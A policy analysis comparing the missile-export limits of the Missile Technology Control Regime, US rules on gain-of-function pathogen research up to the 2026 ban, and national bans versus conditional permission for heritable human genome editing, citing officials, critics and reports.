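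The 300-kilometre, 500-kilogram limit was also used outside the regime. In the CSIS discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025), Tom Karako, who wrote the Marie Kondo paper, said it was the basis for deciding which missiles Libya could keep under its 2004 disarmament deal. Under a separate agreement with the United States, South Korea could in 1979 build missiles that carried 500 kilograms up to 180 kilometres. The two governments raised the range to 300 kilometres in 1997, matching the regime's limit, and to 800 in 2012, then dropped all the restrictions in 2021. CSIS attributes the changes to South Korea's military needs against North Korea. The two governments could change the limit by agreement, so neither had to break or reinterpret it.

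Smaller drones are another way to stay under the limit, because Category I does not cover them. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted them. She also doubted that looser rules would win American companies much business (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). It is hard to tell how much the limit caused this shift, since small drones are also cheaper.

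The strong presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone the size of Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, which carries far less than 500 kilograms. Turkey is also a member of the regime. CSIS nevertheless blames the regime for Ukraine flying Bayraktars rather than American drones in February 2022.

### Sellers outside the regime

The limit could work in 1987 because a few Western countries had most of the technology. It does not bind a seller that never accepted it. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines without joining, but in May 1993 American officials said it was breaking its pledge. That August the United States penalised China by cutting off some high-technology exports, according to press reports listed in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020).

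In 2020 Christopher Ford, then the American assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, still described Chinese companies and individuals as the main source of missile equipment for programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), his official defence of looser drone rules, also said that the worst missile proliferation came from countries outside the regime. That reflects well on members' restraint, but it also means the regime did not reach some of the most dangerous suppliers. Iran and North Korea, which export controls were meant to hold back, now supply Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine.

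*How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) reports that many Middle Eastern countries turned to other suppliers after the United States repeatedly refused to sell them large drones, and that Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq have all bought Chinese drones. A Saudi company has also set up a joint venture with a Chinese one to make military drones. In such cases, the United States lost a sale because of the limit, and the buyer still got drones. China also attaches fewer conditions to how buyers use the drones, according to CSIS.

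These examples are weaker evidence about ballistic missiles. A buyer can fairly easily get a Chinese surveillance drone instead of an American one, but far fewer countries are willing to sell large missiles.

### Why drones strained the rule

An unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres could deliver a nuclear bomb. Large surveillance and attack drones such as the Reaper and Global Hawk meet that threshold, so they belong in Category I. The guidelines do not cover piloted aircraft, however. The United States therefore had to start from a presumption of refusal when an ally asked to buy a slow surveillance drone, but not when it asked for an F-16 fighter, which is much faster and can carry a nuclear bomb.

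Many more machines could now carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres without being the kind of weapon that the regime's founders feared. Ford concluded that rules based on fixed technical parameters work less well as technology changes, and a limit on training compute would face the same problem. He wanted to keep strict controls on cruise missiles and relax those on slower drones.

Some specialists warned that a hostile government might turn a drone into a cruise missile or use it to spread chemical or biological agents. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that such warnings go back at least 25 years, but that RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the risk of conversion. The CRS paper found no clear evidence that any country was acquiring drones for this purpose.

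### How the United States changed its reading

The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. It circulated a paper on drones in 2017, and in March 2018 it proposed that members treat drones below a certain speed as Category II. American officials pressed the idea at nine regime meetings over more than two years and revised it in response to objections. But the regime works by consensus, so one member can block a change. Ford complained of obstruction by a "bellicose geopolitical revisionist", apparently meaning Russia.

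On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the change on its own, saying it would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. This added a speed threshold to the original range and payload thresholds, to help separate ordinary drones from the cruise missiles and advanced combat drones that most worried the administration. Exports still needed case-by-case approval.

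Ford argued that a presumption is not legally a prohibition. He compared it with the presumption of innocence, which a prosecutor can overcome with evidence. Most members and observers had treated the strong presumption as a ban, he wrote, although the guidelines leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned. He was right about the text, but governments are supposed to override the presumption only rarely, and the new policy did so in advance for a whole class of drones.

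Critics worried about the precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing it later for missiles with conventional warheads. Stohl said in 2020 that the new reading would allow other countries to ignore international restraints. According to Janes, a defence publication, the United States said it looked forward to all other members adopting the new standard.

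Van Diepen's prediction partly came true. President Biden kept the 2020 drone policy, and on 3 January 2025 he signed a memorandum that extended the flexibility to some Category I military missiles and space rockets. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) describes more flexible case-by-case review for "certain partners with strong export control systems". The government would still generally refuse to help countries outside the regime acquire Category I military missiles.

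The memorandum also excluded complete factories that would let a buyer produce a Category I system independently. This exclusion is narrower than the ban in the guidelines, which covers Category I production facilities whether or not they are complete or self-sufficient. The memorandum may therefore allow the export of part of a production line, although the White House said its support would remain consistent with the guidelines.

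Van Diepen objected that the new policy would make it harder to stop other countries from using the same discretion to help their own friends, especially under the label of space technology. He argued that Western opposition to the Iranian and North Korean space programmes had been based on applying the same rules to missiles and space rockets (Flatoff 2025, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*).

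Supporters of the memorandum thought the old policy had been stricter than the regime required. Wilson and Swope (2025) argue in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that the United States had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial. It had also declined to encourage new space-launch programmes, even in countries that belonged to the regime, which helped push South Korea towards Russian suppliers. This was a drawback because the guidelines are explicitly not meant to impede civilian space programmes.

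The second Trump administration went further with drones. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests to export them much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. It would still judge each sale individually, but under its general arms export policy, which takes proliferation into account. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed American official who hoped to make the United States the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Saudi Arabia had reportedly asked for more than 100 MQ-9s, the type that includes the Reaper.

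The State Department insisted that the regime remained an important part of American policy. The United States has formally broken no rule, because the regime leaves export decisions to each member. In practice, though, a drone that would have faced a strong presumption of denial before 2020 can now go through the same kind of review as an F-16.

### The limit since 2025

Pressure to loosen the rules has continued. The Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Congress in July to assert more American control over arms sales, including those under the regime. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that the US Commerce Department simplified drone exports to trusted partners in January 2026, and that a later American defence-industrial strategy left open the possibility of easing missile exports further. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and other close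 allies.

The limit still has some force. The United States Studies Centre's *US-Australia relations and the future of missilery* says the regime remains a particular barrier to missile and space cooperation between the two countries, despite the recent reforms. CSIS likewise says that formal changes have been slow to take effect, and that officials added delays and conditions when applying the 2020 drone policy.

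### Programmes slowed, and the case for letting go

The Marie Kondo paper offers the best evidence that the regime worked, even though it calls for radical reform. It credits the strong presumption of denial with "tremendous good" and says the controls raised costs, slowed progress and in a few cases helped to reverse missile programmes, naming Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Argentina also gave up the Condor II, a missile project that had involved Egypt and Iraq.

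Export controls were only one cause. Iraq lost a war in 1991 and then had to accept United Nations weapons inspectors, and South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons at about the same time as its missiles. Still, a country that cannot buy a complete missile or a missile factory has to assemble its missiles from smaller parts, which is slow and gives other governments more opportunities to notice, as the working group of 1983 had intended.

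CSIS argues that the conditions for this success no longer hold. Missile technology is now widely available, and precise guidance lets a small conventional warhead do damage that once required a nuclear one. A missile programme is therefore a much weaker sign that a country wants nuclear weapons. CSIS would keep strict controls on exports to hostile countries but replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies.

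It also argues that allies with good conventional missiles will feel less need for nuclear weapons, and CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* makes a similar case. This is plausible, but South Korea is an awkward example. It has built a large missile force since the restrictions loosened, yet CSIS itself notes that polls there have shown support for nuclear sharing with the United States.

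A rule based on the buyer would remove the problem of outdated numbers, but it would depend on allies keeping the technology to themselves, which they have not always done. In 1978 Taiwan tested a missile, the Ching Feng, allegedly based on American technology and designs it received from Israel.

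## What happened after the United States paused gain-of-function research?

In October 2014 the United States paused funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It replaced that pause with case-by-case review in 2017 and announced a ban in July 2026. The ban applies only to federally funded research, and reviewers still have to decide whether it covers each borderline project.

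### The ferret experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Biologists use it in many fields, usually without danger. The controversy is about experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new species. Scientists do these experiments to predict how a virus might evolve and to prepare vaccines and treatments.

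The dispute began in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed a large share of those known to have caught it. Flu spreads among ferrets much as it does among people, so the altered viruses might have started a pandemic if they had escaped or someone had copied them.

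Anthony Fauci, then head of the US institute that funds research on infectious diseases, defended the work in 2012 by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature and that scientists needed to stay ahead of the threat. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the controversy, and that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, not H5N1. Wain-Hobson is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such experiments. His point about the coronavirus proves little, since H5N1 could still cause a later pandemic. The lack of a risk assessment is a stronger objection, because it left the decision to scientists and funders who wanted the results.

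The flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work in January 2012 to allow time for debate, and resumed it a year later. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that in February 2013 the US government published new rules for research on H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens. No outside body enforced the moratorium, and the researchers themselves decided when to end it.

### From a pause to a review

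The US government paused new funding in October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious among mammals. Agencies could exempt work they considered urgent for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, exempted several projects.

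The pause lasted just over three years. When NIH lifted it in December 2017, proposals to make viruses more dangerous became eligible for government funding again but had to pass an extra review, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). A panel in the health department carried out this review, and very few projects reached it.

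Critics blamed the criteria for review, which covered only viruses that were both highly contagious and highly virulent. In 2022 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, drafted a proposal to extend review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. The reason, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in The New York Times, was that Covid kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola or smallpox, but still devastated the world because it spread so easily.

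Many virologists worried more about a test that was too broad. Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research* describes gain-of-function methods as a key part of many lines of research and not inherently risky. A broad test could delay hundreds of harmless studies to catch a few dangerous ones.

The small number of reviews does not settle this argument. Perhaps few researchers wanted to do such experiments, or some avoided them to escape review. But NIH both funded the research and decided which proposals to send to the panel, and outsiders could not see how many borderline proposals it did not send. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, cites a former insider who says NIH leaders lobbied for a weaker policy and kept the panel's deliberations secret. It also cites a 2021 Washington Post report that Fauci and Francis Collins, then NIH's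 director, had removed the panel's power to block projects. If that is right, the 2017 framework was a conditional pathway in which the panel could only advise.

The White House announced a replacement policy in May 2024. It combined the review of enhanced pandemic pathogens with a separate system for "dual use" research, which someone could misuse to make a weapon. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a reprint of an article from Science, reports that more studies would need special review, although the rules were narrower than a 2023 proposal that many scientists had feared. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the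 risky projects.

The policy would have addressed much of the criticism of the entry test. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had spent a year preparing for it.

### The order of 5 May 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace that policy. It also directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend funding for it in the United States at least until the new policy was ready.

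Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. The biosecurity board had begun discussing reforms in January 2020, so more than five years of work on a stricter review ended before NIH had used it.

In June NIH began suspending existing projects, and by July the suspensions covered dozens of grants. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025), written on behalf of 40 organisations, complained that the suspensions included research long recognised as essential to public health. Live Science, citing Science, reports that NIH moved to cancel some studies that its own scientists had reviewed and judged safe. The 40 organisations represent people who depend on the grants, but the report about NIH's own reviewers supports their complaint. A suspension that starts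 before anyone has agreed on a definition is likely to stop harmless work.

People who wanted tighter rules disagreed about the order. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University molecular biologist and fierce critic of gain-of-function research, called it a "major step" (Reason, 2025). Lipsitch supported it cautiously. Other experts thought its wording was so vague and broad that it could stop low-risk studies with large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

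The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. OSTP approved one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the government released it on 28 July. The suspension continued throughout and had by then lasted more than fourteen months, instead of the roughly four that the order's timetable would have allowed.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the riskiest pathogen work into "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which cannot receive federal money, and "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which can receive it after a review. Both definitions refer to the same seven outcomes:

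- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Research is "dangerous" if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes. It is only "potential" if it "could potentially result" in one. Both kinds must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to an area such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, and gives the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

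The consequences test therefore separates both categories from ordinary research. The two categories differ mainly in how likely the consequences are, but the policy gives no numbers. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define a "substantial risk", so it does not specify how likely the consequences must be before a project that needs a review becomes one that the government cannot fund.

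Researchers first classify their own work, and their institution must certify the classification. If they report a potential case, a committee at the institution helps them write a full risk assessment. The proposal then goes to a new national review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. The policy describes this body as independent, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. However, federal agencies establish it and some of its members will be government officials, so it will be more independent of the researchers than of the government. The funding agency uses the body's recommendation to make its decision, and the body must publish an annual report on its recommendations.

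Reviewers cannot use a laboratory's good safeguards as a reason to approve dangerous research. They must make sure that the project does not belong in the dangerous category, and the researchers must change the experiment if necessary. Under one definition, a safety plan cannot be used to allow even "potential" dangerous research. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that such research can be funded after review. The drafters probably meant that researchers should change a doubtful project until the danger is gone.

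Agency heads can also request an expedited review if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. The body then has at most 30 days to complete the review, but nothing in the text clearly exempts dangerous research from the ban.

### One flu project under the new definitions

Suppose a university team plans to expose seasonal flu virus in a laboratory to a drug that doctors already use, to see how easily the virus could become resistant. Resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so the team has to check its experiment against the definitions.

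It is unclear whether the team "seeks" resistance. One reviewer could say that it does, since the experiment encourages resistant viruses to grow. Another could say that the team only wants to measure a risk and would be happy to find no resistance. If the first reviewer is right, seeking resistance is enough, however unlikely the experiment is to produce it.

If the second reviewer is right, the answer depends on how likely resistance is. If the team expects a 20% chance, for example, that is more than trivial, so the project is at least a potential case. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether 20% is a "substantial risk".

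Both categories also apply only if serious harm to society is possible. An escaped resistant virus might do little damage, because most people have some immunity to seasonal flu and doctors have other drugs. But flu already fills hospitals in bad winters, and the policy gives a surge in admissions as an example of a serious consequence.

| What reviewers conclude about the same experiment | Category | Federal funding |
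|---|---|---|
| An escape could not cause serious harm to society | Neither | Allowed without national review |
| It could, but the team does not seek resistance and the risk of it is not substantial | Potential | Allowed if the national review clears it |
| It could, and the team seeks resistance or faces a substantial risk of it | Dangerous | Prohibited |

According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh any benefit for developing medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but the footnote includes no standard for how much benefit would change the result. The team could perhaps avoid the problem by using a weakened strain, although they might then learn less about the virus that infects people.

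Two flu experts with all the data on this project could still disagree about whether the ban applies. The zero-yield standard for nuclear tests is clearer. Other countries may miss a very small test, but anyone with complete data from it could tell whether it broke the standard.

The definitions are a much better fit for the H5N1 experiments that started the dispute. The teams set out to make the virus spread among mammals, and a pandemic would plainly be a serious consequence for society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering those experiments. He also welcomes the flexible treatment of doubtful cases, because no list can cover everything biologists might do.

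Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier American rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what the research could cause. Researchers could easily check a list, but a list can miss a new threat, much as the fixed numbers in the missile regime were set without modern drones in mind. A rule based on consequences can cover a new threat immediately, but it is harder for researchers to know in advance what it forbids.

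ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, nevertheless describes "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Statement on USG High-Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) calls the distinction between the two categories "ambiguous as written". The microbiologists have an interest in fewer restrictions, but the flu example suggests they are right about the wording.

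Lipsitch, who is harder to dismiss as an opponent of regulation, said implementation could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thinks the policy is intended to chill all kinds of infectious disease research.

The penalties could lead cautious scientists to abandon useful studies rather than risk classifying them wrongly, even if that is not the intention. Researchers who deliberately give a false answer, or fail to recognise and report dangerous results, can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare safe. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight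 of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the microbiology society said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease. But better facilities would not stop someone from misusing published results, which was part of the original objection to the H5N1 work.

### Private money and computer models

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The White House policy similarly states that such research should not take place anywhere under any circumstances, but its prohibition covers only federal money.

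Institutions that receive any federal life-science funding must also look for, and report each year, dangerous research they do with private money. The policy encourages them to stop this research but does not directly forbid it. Institutions with no federal funding do not have to report, although ignoring the policy may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. Other laws, such as those on possessing certain dangerous pathogens, still apply to everyone.

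The drafters acknowledge this gap in a footnote, saying that stopping all such research would require legislation. The 2025 order required OSTP to develop a strategy for research without federal funding, but the 2026 policy leaves that to a working group. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate bill that would create a board to review high-risk research, but that board would also deal with federal funding. A privately funded company could therefore run some experiments that the government considers too dangerous to fund.

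Using funding conditions instead of legislation also makes the rules easy to replace. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that oversight needs to be flexible because policy seldom moves as fast as science. That flexibility also allowed the executive branch to discard a policy in 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. A law would have been slower to pass and update, but a president could not have set it aside so easily.

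The policy also does not restrict most computational work. Researchers can use federal money to develop software, and even to design new biological agents with that software, as long as the work stays on a computer and involves no country, institution or person "of concern". The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent.

Putting the boundary there makes sense because a computer file cannot infect anyone, and the same methods can help to design vaccines. But someone else could copy a dangerous design and make the organism in a laboratory the policy does not cover. The policy lists an "information hazard" as a possible serious consequence of research. In 2022, the biosecurity board had already discussed the risk that software could identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster. For now, OSTP will convene a group to monitor advances where biology and AI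 meet.

### The ban before its review system

The deadlines run from 20 July 2026. Agencies had until 18 October (90 days) to establish the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to issue guidance to research institutions. The government was also to publish its list of foreign "entities of concern" by 17 November. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 (180 days) to set up their own committees.

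NIH seems to have missed its November deadline for issuing guidance on the new pathogen policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes to research rules that was current on 24 November, includes NIH's 13 November guidance on ordering synthetic DNA but none on the pathogen policy. The list may be incomplete, and NIH may have issued the guidance since. The policy is inconsistent about the timetable. NIH had promised its guidance within 120 days, but another passage gives departments 180 days to issue guidance for their own agencies. It is also unclear whether the review body exists yet.

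The delay matters because the ban and the review began at different times. NIH said in a notice to researchers dated 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until its own requirements were ready. It cannot process those projects under the new policy until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Some of the projects may be harmless, but their researchers still have no working procedure for showing it.

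## Have bans on heritable genome editing held better than conditional permission?

The American ban on dangerous pathogen research covers only federal funding, but dozens of countries have made it illegal for anyone to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. No one is publicly known to have broken such a law. The only confirmed births of gene-edited children were in China, where official guidelines forbade the practice but the criminal law did not yet mention it.

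This record is weaker evidence for bans than it looks. Embryo editing is still too unreliable for most doctors to want to try it, so the bans have faced little pressure. No country has tried conditional permission for embryo editing, although Britain has used it for a related technique, with good results so far.

### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Gene editing changes a cell's DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA there, and the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. Doctors already edit somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. American regulators approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, in 2023. In 2025 doctors corrected a single letter of DNA in the liver of a baby with a dangerous metabolic disorder. If such a treatment goes wrong, it can harm the patient, but the patient's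 children are very unlikely to inherit the mistake.

Heritable editing changes a sperm, an egg or an early embryo that a clinic then uses to start a pregnancy. The change can reach every cell of the child's body, including those that make sperm or eggs, so the child's descendants can inherit it. Part of the attraction is that it might be cheap. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that somatic gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, while one entrepreneur in the field estimated that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand.

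The editor may also alter genes it was not meant to touch (off-target effects) or work in only some of the embryo's cells (mosaicism). If the unedited cells form the liver, an edit meant to prevent liver disease might do nothing. A clinic can test a few cells from an embryo, but Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that testing all of them would destroy the embryo.

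Instead of editing an embryo, most couples at risk of passing on a serious disorder can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them, and use one that did not inherit the disorder. A ban on heritable editing therefore gives up less medical benefit than a ban on somatic treatment would.

### What the laws forbid

The main binding treaty is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Andorno, Baylis and colleagues (2020) counted 29 countries that had ratified it in *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Britain is not one of them, but its own law prohibits heritable editing.

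Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Those 96 countries treat laboratory research on edited embryos very differently from pregnancy:

| Policy | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Editing embryos for laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits it | 75 (5 allow exceptions) | 23 (4 allow exceptions) |
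| Explicitly permits it | 0 | 11 |
| Has no policy on it, or an unclear one | 21 | 62 |

Many countries therefore have a category ban, which forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but does not restrict research. This boundary is easier to apply than the American definition of dangerous pathogen research, because experts have little room to disagree about whether a doctor has placed an embryo in a woman's womb and more room to disagree about whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk".

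Two authors of the survey work for the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing. The group argues in *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that the near-consensus among national policies could support a global agreement. The survey's counts do not depend on that opinion, but Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explain in *Response to Levrier re* that they classified the texts and did not predict how courts would apply them. Many of the laws also predate modern gene editing, as *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out, so a court might have to decide whether a rule written about something else applies to it.

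The United States blocks trials of heritable genome editing through a sentence in its annual budget. A company can normally begin a human trial 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency objects. Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. Such an application legally counts as never received, so the 30 days never begin.

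This rider, a provision attached to a spending bill, does not make heritable editing a crime. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) still calls the practice illegal in the United States, which is fair because a clinic that went ahead without the FDA's permission would be breaking the ordinary rules on experimental treatments. But the rider lapses unless Congress renews it every year, and it keeps the FDA from examining a company's evidence, whether good or bad.

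### From "not yet" to "if"

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not call for a permanent ban.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, went further in February 2017. The National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019) summarises the conditions they set for a clinical trial:

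- peer-reviewed laboratory research has clarified the risks and benefits
- there is a compelling medical reason
- the parents have no reasonable alternative
- the trial is as transparent as possible and under strict oversight

Alta Charo, the bioethicist who co-chaired the committee, said that heritable editing was not ready yet but might one day be "safe enough to try", according to KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017). The committee excluded enhancement, meaning changes that would improve a healthy child. Marcy Darnovsky, who ran the Center for Genetics and Society, doubted that this restriction would last, and the committee acknowledged that enhancement could be hard to distinguish from treatment. For example, an edit that treats muscular dystrophy might also make a healthy person stronger.

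Few other expert groups went this far. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of such statements, found that most opposed heritable editing for the time being. But in July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, concluded that such editing could be acceptable in some circumstances, though it did not recommend an immediate change in the law, as Williams notes in *Bioethics Council*.

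Four months later He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable CCR5, a gene the virus usually needs to enter cells. A third child from an edited embryo was born later.

Critics of the academies argued that a scientist who went ahead while experts said "not yet" would plainly have been defying them, but could claim to have met their conditions once they published some. He Jiankui reportedly cited the 2017 report in his application for ethical approval. Andorno and colleagues argued more generally that a small group of scientists and bioethicists was abandoning a restraint that dozens of countries had written into law.

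He Jiankui did not meet the conditions for permission. He worked in secret, and his medical reason was poor, because clinics can wash the sperm of a man with HIV so that he does not infect his partner or child. There is still no proof that the edit protected the girls from HIV. Someone willing to ignore the conditions might also have ignored a ban.

The 2017 report may have given He an excuse, but the weakness of Chinese law probably mattered more. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists China among four countries that forbade human genome editing only through guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws. The academies' conditions had no force in China either, and there was no regulator to check whether He met them. His case is therefore mainly evidence about unenforced rules, whether they forbid an activity or set conditions for it.

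China had no law against heritable editing, so the court convicted He of illegal medical practice. In 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo in a woman can itself be a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years in the worst cases.

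He Jiankui's announcement came just before the second international summit, in Hong Kong. The organisers issued a statement condemning his work and saying the risks were still too great for clinical trials. But *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the same statement as saying it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, so the scandal did not make the organisers return to simply saying "not yet".

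### A fixed pause or a list of conditions

In March 2019, a group of scientists and ethicists proposed a different response in *Nature*. The group included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Eric Lander, who headed a large genetics institute in Massachusetts. They wanted countries to pledge not to allow any heritable editing for an initial period of perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the case openly and judged that its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research would continue throughout. Lander had called the 2017 report "very thoughtful", so his support for a moratorium suggests that He Jiankui's experiment had changed some minds.

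The heads of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society replied that they shared these concerns, but they did not endorse the moratorium. They pointed instead to an international commission they had set up to define criteria for judging proposed trials.

The two approaches were closer than the dispute suggested. Lander's group expected countries to consider exceptions eventually, and the academies agreed that nobody should try heritable editing yet. They differed on what should happen while the science was immature. A fixed pause would have given governments time to debate whether to allow the practice, while the commission was already working out how it might begin. The proposed moratorium never became an international agreement.

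In its September 2020 report, the commission said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes to human embryos without unwanted ones. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, to edits that produce a DNA sequence already common in healthy people, and to parents with little or no chance of having an unaffected child without editing.

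That last condition excludes most families. Everyone has two copies of most genes. A recessive disorder appears only when both copies are faulty, while a dominant disorder needs just one faulty copy. This gives the following odds:

| Parents | Chance that an embryo is unaffected | Could they be among the first users? |
|---|---|---|
| Both healthy carriers of cystic fibrosis, which is recessive | 75% | No |
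| One has a single faulty copy for a dominant disorder | 50% | No |
| Both have a single faulty copy for the same dominant disorder | 25% | Possibly, if IVF with testing has failed |
| Both have cystic fibrosis | 0% | Yes |
| One has two faulty copies for a dominant disorder | 0% | Yes |

If a couple tests five embryos and each has a 50% chance of being affected, the chance that all five are affected is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has a 75% chance, it is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. The commission set the boundary for its exception at 25% unaffected, where testing is much more likely to find no unaffected embryo.

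A couple can fall outside this boundary and still strongly want editing. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra of New York. Nicole has familial adenomatous polyposis, a usually dominant disorder that leads to colon cancer, and she lost most of her large intestine at 13. About half of the couple's embryos should be unaffected, but several rounds of IVF gave them only one unaffected embryo, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. They would probably not qualify for the first uses under the commission's criteria. They have since invested in a company developing embryo editing and given it three affected embryos for research.

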